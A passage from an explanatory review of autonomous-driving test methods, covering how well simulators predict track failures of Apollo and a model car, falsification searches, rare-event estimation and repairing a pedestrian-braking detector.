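| **Safe in simulation** | 14 | 1 (false confidence) |
| **Unsafe in simulation** | 3 (false alarms) | 5 |

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is 24% to 91% for the first percentage and 68% to 99.8% for the second. These intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 23 runs were independent, when the runs are repeats of only seven tests. Still, the simulator probably did better than chance. If the six unsafe runs had fallen at random among the 23, there would have been less than a 1% chance that five or more of them were runs of F1 or F2.

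The 93.3% is less reassuring than it sounds, because nearly all of the original 1,294 tests passed in simulation. If the rates from the track applied to all of them, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would be real, but about 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes would also be real failures, and the simulator would have missed five out of six real failures. The true number of missed failures is probably much lower, since the one false pass came from a test chosen for being close to unsafe ones. S1 and S2 had no unsafe runs, but they had only five runs between them, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

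That false pass was in M3, which had a larger margin in simulation than S1. A tester who went by the margin alone would have called M3 the safer test, but the team classed it as marginal because similar tests had failed. The margin measures how close one run came to breaking the requirement, not how small a change in the pedestrian's timing would make the car break it. That timing always changes a little when a person releases the dummy by hand.

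The margin also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. The run that hit the dummy had a margin of −0.44 m, while a run of F2 reached −0.92 m without a collision. This can happen because the formula uses the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. When that distance is 2.4 m, a pedestrian in front of the car is 30 cm from the bumper, but one beside it is almost 1.5 m from the door.

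Newer rules use outlines instead. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, wrote 19 driving rules as formulas or as quantities to minimise. Their rule on pedestrians and cyclists requires that the car's outline never overlap theirs, and it scores a collision by the kinetic energy involved. To test how much a rule's wording matters, they used the rules to rank the two driven paths in each of a set of pairs, then compared the rankings with people's choices. When they changed the rule on keeping to the correct side of the road to check only the car's centre, 69 rankings changed, and agreement with people fell from 81% to 79%.

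### The same test, run twice

In the five track runs of M2, the car's closest approach to the dummy ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. Some of this variation arose because the dummy's release and the car's starting position were never exactly the same. To see how much variation remained without these differences, Fremont and colleagues extracted the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times.

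The five simulations still differed, although the simulator is deterministic. The variation therefore came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator, where small differences in message timing can change what the software does next. The team measured the differences with the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest deviation between two paths in space or time. Two otherwise identical paths score 1 if they are a metre apart at one point, or if one runs a second late throughout. On average, repeated simulations differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7 and from the track run by 5 to 11. The largest simulated margin in the seven tests was only 3.45 m, so no margin was large enough to guarantee that the real car would stay clear of the pedestrian.

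This variation also affects how to interpret the two-by-two table. Each simulated verdict came from one run, and F1 failed by only 27 cm, so it might have passed on a second try. If a test fails half the time, one simulated run and one track run will disagree half the time, even with a perfect simulator. F1 failed in two of its four track runs, so its two "false alarms" may not reflect any error in the simulator. A fairer comparison would use how often each test fails in simulation and on the track, and the extra simulated runs would take little effort.

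Later studies found similar variation in other systems. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes lift-dispatching software that makes different decisions in identical tests. The simulator is deterministic there too, but the software assigns lifts using a randomised search. The simulator can also cause the variation. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, in which a third of the scenarios could give different results when repeated. Changing the simulator can also change the results. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows one lane-keeping system driving the same road quite differently in three simulators.

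### Why the car failed

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to see what Apollo had perceived, predicted and planned. They offer these causes as hypotheses:

- **Planning, four runs:** Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and going first.
- **Prediction, one run:** it expected the pedestrian to walk around the car, so it moved forward.
- **Perception, one run:** it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. This was the run with the collision, in which the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood still.

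If they are right, a perfect pedestrian detector would have prevented the worst failure but, as with SMIRK's collisions, not the other five.

The two unsafe runs of F1 also had different causes: planning failed in simulation, and perception failed on the track. A simulated failure and a real one can therefore fall in the same cell of the table despite having different causes. A developer who repaired the planner after seeing F1 fail in simulation might still have a car that hits the dummy on the track.

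### Searching for rarer failures

Random search worked for the crossing because failures were common. When 2% of tests fail, about 150 random tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, by the 3/n rule. Better driving systems fail less often. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated cut-in, adding random errors to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle was. A simple driver model from academic research crashed in 40% of random runs, but the commercial software did not crash in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours.

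An optimising search uses the margin to decide what to try next. Suppose that three random tests of the crossing have margins of 4.1, 3.0 and 0.4 m. All three pass, so the verdicts don't show where to look for a failure, but the third test's low margin is a reason to try values close to the ones it used. The search repeats this, moving towards lower margins until one falls below zero. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) used such a search on a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. When the broken-down car was orange, the neural network did not recognise the cones in front of it, and the approaching car changed lanes too late and crashed, a failure that few people would have thought to test for.

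The drawback is that a search which has found one failure tends to keep finding it. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, divide the range of each parameter into intervals and choose the interval j with the highest value of

Q_j = μ_j + √(2 ln t / T_j)

where μ_j is the share of tests in that interval that failed, T_j is the number of tests there and t is the number of tests overall. After 100 tests, an interval with 40 tests and a 30% failure rate scores 0.78. One with only five tests and no failures scores 1.36, so the search goes there next. In their experiments, this method found slightly fewer failures than a search that only pursued past failures, but they were more varied.

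Warner and colleagues faced the same choice with the truck. In one method, a learning program chose the position errors and earned rewards for causing collisions with errors that were as likely as possible. It produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly all of them followed a similar pattern. In the other, a generative model learned repeatedly from the 30% of error sequences that brought the vehicles closest together. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and needed errors about as likely as those in the random runs. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, but the planner could have prevented the other five. Nobody has yet checked whether any of them would happen to a real truck.

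A learned search is not always better than a random one. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a replication study, compared a learned search with two random searches. The learned search found violations of more requirements than one random search, but did not differ significantly from the other.

The 94.6% is obviously not the truck's crash rate, since the search was trying to make it crash. Rare-event methods also steer towards failures, but then correct for having done so. One of them, importance sampling, estimates the probability of failure as

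P ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failing tests x

where N is the number of tests, p(x) is how likely the test conditions are in real use and q(x) is how likely the search was to pick them. Suppose that 2% of real crossings fall in a dangerous region and the search puts half of its tests there. Each failure in that region then counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a failure. If 30 of 100 tests fail, all of them in that region, the estimate is 1.2% instead of 30%. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use related methods, but that these struggle when a scenario has many parameters.

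### From one crossing to the road

Importance sampling needs p, which the GoMentum experiment did not have. The team chose the three ranges and made every value equally likely, so the 2% describes their test space, not how often pedestrians hesitate dangerously. The experiment also tested only one kind of situation, while the overall probability of failure depends on all of them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) calculates that probability as Herd and colleagues do, weighting each scenario by how often it occurs. If crossings like this one made up one in 1,000 situations and the car failed in 2% of them, they would add 2 in 100,000 to the total.

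The same reasoning shows when testing by scenario is a good way to find faults. Suppose a team divides its tests equally among 100 scenarios, and a fault appears in only one. If that scenario makes up 0.1% of driving, it gets ten times as many tests as it would in ordinary driving. If it makes up 10%, it gets a tenth as many, and the team would do better to test by driving at random.

One scenario with one car, running a version of Apollo from January 2019, is enough to show that a failure exists, but not how often simulators are right or how safe Apollo is. A search in simulation led the team to a real collision within eight track runs. Picking a few tests by hand could easily have missed it, since the plots showed no simple relation between the parameters and the failures.

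Chang and colleagues later simulated a wider range of situations, testing two driving programs in 227 scenarios, 27 of them based on reports of real collisions. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 77% and 99% of the runs broke at least one rule. These percentages are not very informative, because there are 19 rules and they include passenger comfort. Chang and colleagues therefore rank the rules and give each a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it. When each rule has its own rank, breaking one counts for more than breaking all the rules below it combined.

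Track testing is harder to scale up. Five years after GoMentum, several of the same researchers proposed a way to avoid some of it. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) describes how to search recordings of real drives for moments that match a Scenic program for a simulated failure. Engineers can then run the detector on the real images to see whether it makes the same mistake, without a dummy or a crew of eight. The test is not closed-loop, so it could show that Apollo loses sight of a hesitating pedestrian for a second, but not whether the car would then hit them.

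## One small car tested in four ways

When the simulator and track results differed at GoMentum, the team could not tell which part of the simulation was responsible. A simulator imitates both what the sensors detect and how the car moves, and either imitation can be wrong. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these two sources of error by replacing simulated parts with real ones step by step, using a car small enough to drive around a room. An earlier study of such a car, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), had measured a gap between virtual and physical tests but did not compare any set-ups that combined simulated and real parts.

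### What is real in each test

The car was a Donkey Car, an open-source model car, with a camera and a lidar-type depth sensor that measures distances up to 5 m. Four infrared cameras at the corners of the track recorded its position to within a millimetre.

The study divides the reality gap into three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The actuation gap is the difference between how the simulated and the real car respond to the same command. Together they produce the behaviour gap, the difference in what the car does.

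| Set-up | How the car moves | What its sensors show |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real surroundings with virtual obstacles added |
| Full reality | Real | Real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove around the real floor while the infrared cameras tracked its position. The simulator drew what the car would see from that position, and the driving system received only these images. The driving system's commands moved the real car, which changed the next image.

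In mixed reality, the simulator drew only the obstacles, and software pasted them into the real camera image. For the depth sensor, the software compared the real and simulated distances at each pixel and kept the shorter one, because a nearer object hides a farther one. Hitting a virtual obstacle could not damage the car.

The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns a camera image into driving commands, trained on 50 laps of real driving in the first room. The modular system groups nearby points from the depth sensor into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it. Its obstacle detection uses fixed rules, so only the end-to-end system is learned. The modular system also got its position from the infrared cameras, even in the real runs, which made those runs slightly easier than driving with on-board sensors alone.

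Each of the three scenarios had two obstacles. In the easy one, both stood on straight sections with plenty of room to react. In the harder one, the first stood on a bend and the second immediately after it. The third scenario was in a different room, with a different floor colour, narrower lane markings and no centre line.

### Where the verdicts differed

A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table gives the number of failures and the number of runs.

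| System and scenario | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Full reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
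| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the harder scenario, the simulator gave the wrong result for both systems, but in opposite directions. The end-to-end system left the lane in every simulated run and in none of the real ones. The modular system passed every simulated run, but in the real runs it hit an obstacle twice and left the lane twice.

In the new room, the end-to-end system passed every simulated run, but the real car left the track each time, after completing 37% of the lap on average. This was probably because the real room contained a background that the network had never seen and the simulator did not reproduce. With the same network and simulator, the error in the other room was the opposite, with simulated failures that did not occur in reality. No fixed allowance, such as assuming that the real car does somewhat better than the simulated one, would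 have corrected both errors. Statistical methods can correct simulator results using real runs, but here they would have needed real runs from both rooms.

Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing in every scenario. With the modular system, the collisions also happened in the same place as in reality, though the car left the lane at slightly different points. The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures happened elsewhere on the track, one at the other obstacle, so they hardly count as even partial agreement with the real-world results.

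The team also compared the paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. For the end-to-end system in the harder scenario, the distance from the real path was 3.25 m in pure simulation, 3.55 m in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests and 0.30 m in mixed reality. The first two distances are large partly because the car stopped about halfway round in those tests, so they add little to the finding that it failed.

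### Tracing the failures to perception

Comparing the set-ups in order shows why the end-to-end system failed in the harder scenario. It failed all five runs with the simulated car, and still failed all five when the real car replaced it. It had no failures once the drawn images were replaced with mixed images, which are real camera images with only the obstacles pasted in. The network had learned from real images, and the drawn ones looked quite different. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, while the mixed images scored 0.93. Some of that improvement is automatic, because most of a mixed image is the real camera image.

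The modular system allows a more direct test because its obstacle detection and planner are separate. Lambertenghi and colleagues switched off the detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. Removing a component to see what depends on it is called an ablation.

| Modular system, harder scenario | Pure simulation | Full reality |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles detected by the sensor | 0 of 8 failed | 4 of 8 failed |
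| True obstacle positions supplied | 0 of 8 failed | 0 of 8 failed |

The real car's failures disappeared in the simulator, so they depended on errors in perception. According to the study, obstacles appeared too late in the real car's sensor data and caused the failures. The same detection software received cleaner data in the simulator and found the obstacles in time.

The planner may still be partly at fault. In the ablation, it received the positions of obstacles that no sensor could yet have detected, and a planner that slowed down before bends might have coped with late detection. The same experiment is impossible with the end-to-end system, which has no separate step at which to insert the true positions.

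The car's movement mattered less than one might expect, given how badly the simulator imitated it. When the team sent identical commands to both cars, the real car travelled 2.87 m and the simulated car travelled 0.87 m further, an error of 30%. The simulated car also turned left in a circle with a radius of 0.98 m instead of 1.79 m. Its right turns were only 14% too tight, probably because the real car steers unevenly and the simulator had been tuned on right turns. The simulated car's reported average speed was 0.43 m/s too low, which is inconsistent with it travelling further in the same time.

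In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, most of these errors fell almost to zero, which is unsurprising because the same real car received the same commands.

Yet when the planner had the true obstacle positions, the simulated and real cars both passed every run, and their paths were only 0.25 m apart. Feedback probably kept such large errors from doing much harm. The controller checks the car's position and issues a new command about 20 times a second. If the car turns too sharply, the next few commands correct it, but they cannot correct for an obstacle that the system has not yet detected.

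### How far the results extend

The differences between simulation and reality are less certain than they look in the table. If the end-to-end system were equally likely to fail in both, a split as extreme as five failures to none would occur about once in 126 attempts. On the same assumption, a split as extreme as the modular system's four to none, in eight runs each, would occur about once in 13 attempts, and one as extreme as the three to none in the new room about once in 10. Like those for GoMentum, these calculations assume that repeats of the same test are independent.

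The modular system's failure rate of one half also depends partly on when the team stopped testing. They drove the real car until it had at least four successful runs, and the fourth success came on the eighth run. After seven runs, the failure rate was four in seven.

For similar reasons, the perfect score for mixed reality involved some luck. Even an exact copy of a car that fails half the time would have only a 27% chance of failing exactly four times in eight runs. Chance could also explain why the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up produced only two failures, so two failures don't show that the set-up underestimates the failure rate. The evidence against that set-up is where the car failed and the end-to-end system's five false alarms.

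Perception may also matter more in this study than it would on a road. The simulator's graphics were fairly plain, which Lambertenghi and colleagues say may have enlarged the gap. The model car was light and moved at around walking pace or slower, so it had time to correct its course. At 16 m/s, SMIRK hit a pedestrian even though it had detected them in the first possible image. On a wet road, a 30% error in how a full-sized car responds to its controls could easily decide whether it stops in time.

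Researchers have already used mixed reality with full-sized cars. Sim-on-Wheels, for example, adds virtual traffic to what a real car perceives. A virtual pedestrian could start walking at exactly the right moment, unlike GoMentum's hand-released dummy. But mixed reality still needs a real car, a safe place to drive it and accurate tracking, and it runs no faster than real time. If a test needs snow on a dry day, someone has to simulate the snow too.

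The pasted obstacles must also appear in the right place. With one obstacle 120 cm ahead, the boxes around the real and virtual obstacles shared 90% of the total area they covered. With two obstacles side by side at 160 cm, the overlap fell to 29%, which SMIRK's testers would have counted as a missed detection. Lens distortion near the edges of the image probably caused the drop.

### Combining several simulators

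A second simulator is cheaper than a track with motion-capture cameras. If a car fails in two simulators built by different people, the failure is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them.

In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues tried this with three lane-keeping networks. They ran each network on the same generated roads in two simulators, grouped the roads by features such as the number of bends, and multiplied the two simulators' failure rates for each group. In one group of roads with three bends, a network failed in one simulator but not in the other, so the combined failure rate was zero. The network also passed on these roads in the reference system.

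The researchers tested each network with plain simulated images and with images made to look more realistic, which gave six cases. In four of them, the combined prediction identified failures better than either simulator alone. But the predictions were compared with a digital twin of a model car, which is a simulator built to copy that car. The result therefore shows that two general simulators can predict failures in a more specialised one, but it doesn't show whether they can predict failures in a real car.

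Multiplying the two failure rates removes false alarms, but it can also make the car look safer than it is, which is the wrong way for a safety test to err. If a car fails half its runs in both simulators, the combined figure is only 25%. If it fails every run in one and none in the other, the combined figure is zero, even if the first simulator is right.

The method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* combines the simulators earlier, during the search for failures. It runs each road in two simulators and moves towards roads on which the car fails in both. A failure counts as valid if the car fails in all three of the study's simulators. On average, 70% of the failures found this way were valid, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator. Some of this advantage comes from the definition, because a failure in two simulators only has to recur in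 the third to count as valid.

The best pair of simulators also depended on the system. With one pair, 99% of the failures were valid for one lane-keeping network but only 25% for another. A team would need to know which pair suits its system before relying on agreement between its simulators.

Simulators can also produce matching results because they share the same error. The modular system on the model car failed in reality because obstacles appeared late in the data from a real depth sensor. It would have appeared safe in any number of simulators with clean depth data.

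### From realistic images to matching verdicts

In their October 2026 survey of 235 studies on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 179 (76%) proposed ways to reduce the gap, while the other 56 only measured it. Perception was the most common single focus, with 84 studies. Of the 103 studies that proposed a remedy without also measuring the gap, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether the remedy worked.

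A smaller gap helps a tester only if it makes simulated verdicts more reliable. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two causal steps from the gap to the verdict, which need separate evidence. A discrepancy, such as unrealistic lighting, may change how the driving system behaves, and that behaviour may then change the verdict.

For the braking car, the first link breaks if a developer improves the simulated lighting but the detector still finds the pedestrian in the same images as before. The second can break if the simulated brakes respond 50 milliseconds too early. At 16 m/s, the real car would then stop 0.8 m further on than the simulated one. If the simulated car stops 5 m short of the pedestrian, the error changes the car's behaviour but not the verdict. If it stops half a metre short, the real car would hit the pedestrian, and comparing simulated and real images would not reveal the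 error.

The model car's easy and harder scenarios used the same network, the same room and the same simulated graphics. All five simulated verdicts were correct in the easy scenario, and all five were false alarms in the harder one. A tester therefore could not have judged which verdicts to trust from image quality alone, because their accuracy also depended on how much room for error the scenario left.

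A better measure of image quality would help with the first link. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) proposes comparing only the parts of an image that the network's decision depends on. The method finds these parts separately in a real image and its synthetic counterpart, for example by looking for changes that would alter the network's output. A network might steer correctly in both images but rely on the lane marking in one and a shadow in the other, which a comparison of outputs would miss. The study also uses the measure to improve the synthetic images. But even if the network relies on the same features in both, the car can still brake differently in simulation than on the road, so the second link would remain untested.

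Few studies collect the data needed to examine the whole chain. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted most of the measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies used more than one family, nine used at least three and three used all four. These counts may be slightly low, because the survey does not list the model-car study among those with safety outcomes, although that study counts collisions. But a study can measure all four without checking whether one affects another, and the survey could not establish how many studies had checked for such effects.

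Other researchers often cannot fill in the missing steps, because 188 of the studies (80%) release no code, data or other material. The survey covers only peer-reviewed papers in English since 2018, so manufacturers may have better unpublished evidence. The published evidence on model cars and combined simulators is also not very independent, because Stocco co-wrote the four-way study, both studies of combined simulators, *Mind the Gap!* and the survey.

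Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend testing the chain with paired tests in which researchers deliberately change discrepancies. They also want studies to report how often each kind of disagreement occurs, and to separate routine scenarios from borderline ones. The ablation on the model car did part of this by removing the perception errors, which removed the real failures. The reverse experiment would add the real sensor's delays to the simulator. If the simulated car then failed in about half of its runs, at the same obstacles as the real one, that would be good reason to think these delays were the discrepancy that mattered.

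## Using simulated failures to repair a braking system

Bennaceur and colleagues propose a procedure called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail) for deciding what to change after a simulated failure, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, and try it on a simulated braking car. They treat each failure as a counterexample to D, S ⊨ R, the claim that the machine as built (S) meets the requirement (R) in every situation the domain assumptions (D) allow. At least one of D, S and R therefore has to change. S includes the training data, the network and the braking rules, so there are many possible repairs.

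### From a failed run to an obstacle

REAL generates its scenarios from a grammar, which lists the parts of a scenario and the values each may take. The simplest version combines an actor, an environment and a behaviour, for example a child, in fog, crossing from left to right. An evolutionary search then varies and recombines the scenarios, favouring those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily. Because every scenario comes from the grammar, an engineer can trace a failure back to the values that produced it. But the search cannot find a failure involving a dog unless the grammar includes dogs.

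Some of the failures are irrelevant. For example, if a pedestrian appears one metre in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no braking system could prevent the collision. REAL counts a failure against the system only if the scenario is physically plausible and within the ODD. It calls these failures valid and all others spurious.

The engineers have to write the rule that separates the two. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, a study that Bennaceur co-wrote, give a precise one for two cars on a simulated motorway. One car learns to make the other crash, and a crash counts only if the first car left enough room when it began its manoeuvre. When both are in the same lane, the room needed is

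d = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2a + v_f τ + 5 m

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a is their maximum braking of 5 m/s² and τ is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and a car pulls in ahead at 25 m/s, d is 27.5 + 6 + 5 = 38.5 m. A crash after a closer cut-in is invalid, and the attacking car loses points for it.

Such a rule can also discard real faults. Another rule in *Dynasto* rejects any crash in which the attacking car was behind the tested car, in the same lane and accelerating. This sensibly excludes deliberate ramming, but it would also exclude a crash in which the tested car brakes hard for a shadow and an accelerating car behind it cannot stop. Such crashes are one of the main dangers of ghost braking.

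The next step is to group the valid failures and name the condition that prevents the car from meeting its requirement. REAL calls this condition an obstacle, a term from an established method for modelling requirements. Bad weather is an obstacle because it breaks the assumption that pedestrians are visible. A child's small size is a different kind of obstacle, because the detector may miss a child who is in plain view. The difference affects which repairs are acceptable, since a manufacturer can exclude thick fog from the ODD but can hardly exclude children from a system meant to protect pedestrians.

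Bennaceur and colleagues grouped the failures by hand, which would be slow if there were many. Humeniuk and colleagues automated the grouping by turning each crash into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and clustering similar sequences. This reduced about 200 failures per system to about 12 patterns, which people then examined.

### What the simulated car missed

The car's detector was YOLOv5s, the smaller of two versions of a widely used network, trained on the COCO photo collection. The team tested it in the CARLA simulator.

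| What varied | Runs | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and place | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Adult or child | Not reported | Children consistently missed |
| Long or short distance, and direction | 15 for each of 4 combinations, for both adult and child | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 each for adult and child | Late braking for an adult in bright clothing; children still unreliable |
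| 50% fog | 5 each for adult and child | Children consistently missed; adults sometimes detected late |

The team grouped these into three obstacles: small pedestrians, poor contrast or cluttered backgrounds, and fog.

Most of the experiments varied one or two factors and held the rest fixed. That makes causes easier to identify, but it hides interactions like the one between clothing and street lighting in the US insurers' tests. A person in bright clothing might be easy to detect on a clear day but almost invisible in fog, and these experiments would not show it. They also provide little evidence of the evolutionary search's value, since an engineer could have thought to include a child in the tests without using the search.

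The name of the first obstacle is a hypothesis about the cause of the failures. A child 1.1 m tall at 20 m looks as tall in the image as a 1.7 m adult at about 31 m. If small size in the image is the problem, the detector should also miss adults who are further away. But the adult failure the team singles out happened at short distance, and the team suspects background clutter caused it. Placing an adult at the matching distance would be a simple way to test whether size or some other feature of the child figures causes the misses.

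### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but violations continued at short distance |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions fell from 100% to 0% in previously failing scenarios in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and failures with children and fog remained |
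| Graded braking, with no retraining | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| More precise requirements and ODD | Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger network's violations to its slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image compared with 5.62 for the smaller network. But at 50 km/h, a car travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. The delay could matter more if it made the software miss a whole image, but a camera taking 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds between them, enough time for either network to process one.

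A more likely explanation is that the larger network still did not recognise the pedestrians early enough. Its accuracy score, mean average precision, averages results over many images and over increasingly strict standards for how well each box must fit. The score can rise because the boxes fit more tightly around people the smaller network had already found, which would not help the car brake for people that network had missed.

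Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on new examples. The tests with 1,000 examples and with 50 differed in more than the number of examples, so their contrasting results don't establish that a few corrections are not enough. The 50 were failures that the team had labelled by hand, and only 45 of them went into training. Even after the maximum of 16 passes, the network had processed 720 images, fewer than in a single pass through the larger set, so the smaller set may have failed partly because the training was so short.

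Graded braking changes the system around the network so that the car starts to brake when the detector is 30% confident and brakes fully above 85%. This is a sensible way to use a weak detection, although braking at half strength doubles the braking distance. There were 2 collisions in 25 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the collision rate is roughly 1% to 26%. The larger gap in the evidence is that the results do not include a rate of unnecessary braking, or ghost braking, for this repair. A lower threshold will normally make a car brake more often for things that are not pedestrians.

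*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports similar success with a different repair outside the network. Its software uses a model of the perception network's past errors to correct the network's output while the car is driving. In CARLA, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios when it received the true positions, but in only 9 when it relied on the network's uncorrected output. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the network's errors were outside the range the model had learned, so the correction could no longer guarantee safety.

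Making the requirements more precise does not change what the car does. If the team decides that 50% fog is outside the operational design domain (ODD), the fog failures count as spurious and the same car passes. The team should still report these failures, or a reader could think the detector had improved when only the requirements had narrowed.

Bennaceur and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the braking system needed coordinated changes at several levels, rather than new data or a better model alone. Fine-tuning alone removed every reported collision with children in normal weather and every braking failure in 50% fog, while the 8% came from graded braking without retraining. They also write that failures linked to clothing and bad weather remained after fine-tuning. That would be a reason for further repairs, but it is hard to reconcile with 100% success in fog.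 They do say that the study was not designed to show that REAL works better than other procedures.

### Learning to recognise the simulator's children

The 1,000 examples came from CARLA-BSP, a dataset made in CARLA, the same simulator used for the tests. Its pedestrians use four body models: a man, a woman, a boy and a girl (Wielgosz, López and Riaz, *CARLA-BSP*, 2023). Clothing, hair and skin colour vary, but every child has one of two bodies. The fine-tuned detector may therefore have learned only what children look like in CARLA, which would be enough to pass the tests but of little use on a road.

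The improvement in fog fits this explanation. Bennaceur and colleagues say they used the dataset partly to cover poor visibility, but its documentation does not list weather among the recorded attributes. If the 1,000 images showed clear weather, the network learned to find children in fog without training on any foggy images. It may have generalised, or it may have learned the simulator's few child figures so well that it recognised them through fog.

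The original failures may also have been false alarms, because the detector was trained on photographs but tested on computer graphics. In the model-car experiments, a network trained on real images failed all five simulated runs of one scenario and none of the real ones. By contrast, SMIRK's detector, trained on simulated adults, detected a simulated child in nearly every image. Perhaps YOLOv5s could already recognise real children, and fine-tuning only taught it to recognise them in CARLA's graphics. If so, fine-tuning would reduce the simulated collision rate from 100% to 0% without making the braking system any safer for real children.

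Wielgosz and colleagues had some evidence that their simulated data did not transfer well to real footage. They trained networks to reconstruct the positions of pedestrians' joints from incomplete data. A network trained only on their simulated dataset, CARLA-BSP, placed 21% of the joints correctly in real footage, compared with 76% for one trained on real footage. Part of the gap came from converting between two ways of describing a skeleton. The network trained on CARLA-BSP also tended to turn people to the right, which suggests a bias in the simulated data. Detecting people is a different task, but this bias could matter to a car that must recognise people crossing in either direction.

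### Earlier and newer retraining loops

Retraining on failures is older than REAL. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) generated road scenes by pasting pictures of cars onto backgrounds. They added half of the scenes that a car detector got wrong to its training set and used the other half for testing. On average, retraining on the failures raised precision (the share of reported cars that were real) by 14 percentage points on sets of such failures, compared with 5 points for the usual method of cropping, flipping and blurring existing images.

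They also looked for patterns in the failures, much as REAL looks for obstacles. In a table of 500 failures, 13 involved a white car driving away on a forest road with the other cars facing the camera. When they focused the search on such patterns, they found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random search.

Repeating the loop made new failures harder to find. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the team stopped the fourth after more than 50. Dreossi and colleagues treat this growing effort as an informal measure of assurance. It suggests that failures were becoming rarer, but only among scenes their generator could produce. They deliberately took all training and test images from that generator and left real images to future work.

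Their results also show that repeated repairs can bring back old faults. The best detector from the second round had a precision of 86% on failures from the first round. All four detectors from the third round did worse on those failures, with precision between 71% and 84%, although the training set had only grown. A team therefore has to rerun its old tests after each round. For the braking car, that includes tests with adults and with no pedestrian at all, since a detector fine-tuned on children might get worse at both.

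Newer methods automate more of the loop. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) describes a program that finds the scenes and object types a detector handles worst, edits similar training scenes to produce more examples, and retrains the detector. It then looks for the detector's new weaknesses. *CounterPlay* (2026) applies the idea to driving decisions. When a simulated car fails, the method returns to an earlier moment, tries more cautious or more aggressive driving from there, and trains the car on the attempts that succeed. It has to go back far enough because, in the last second before a crash, it may be too late to avoid it.

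### What happens on real images

A team can check whether a repair carries over to real images by testing the network on them before and after the repair. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand did this in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024), using a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The network had been trained on 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes, a collection from European cities. They searched a simulator for scenes that the network labelled badly, used a second network to turn those scenes into realistic pictures, and added up to 900 of the pictures to the training set. The score below is the overlap between the predicted and true areas covered by cars, measured on other Cityscapes photographs.

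| Training | Median overlap |
|---|---|
| Original network | 0.82 |
| Longer training on the same photographs | 0.84 |
| Raw simulator images found by the search | 0.85 |
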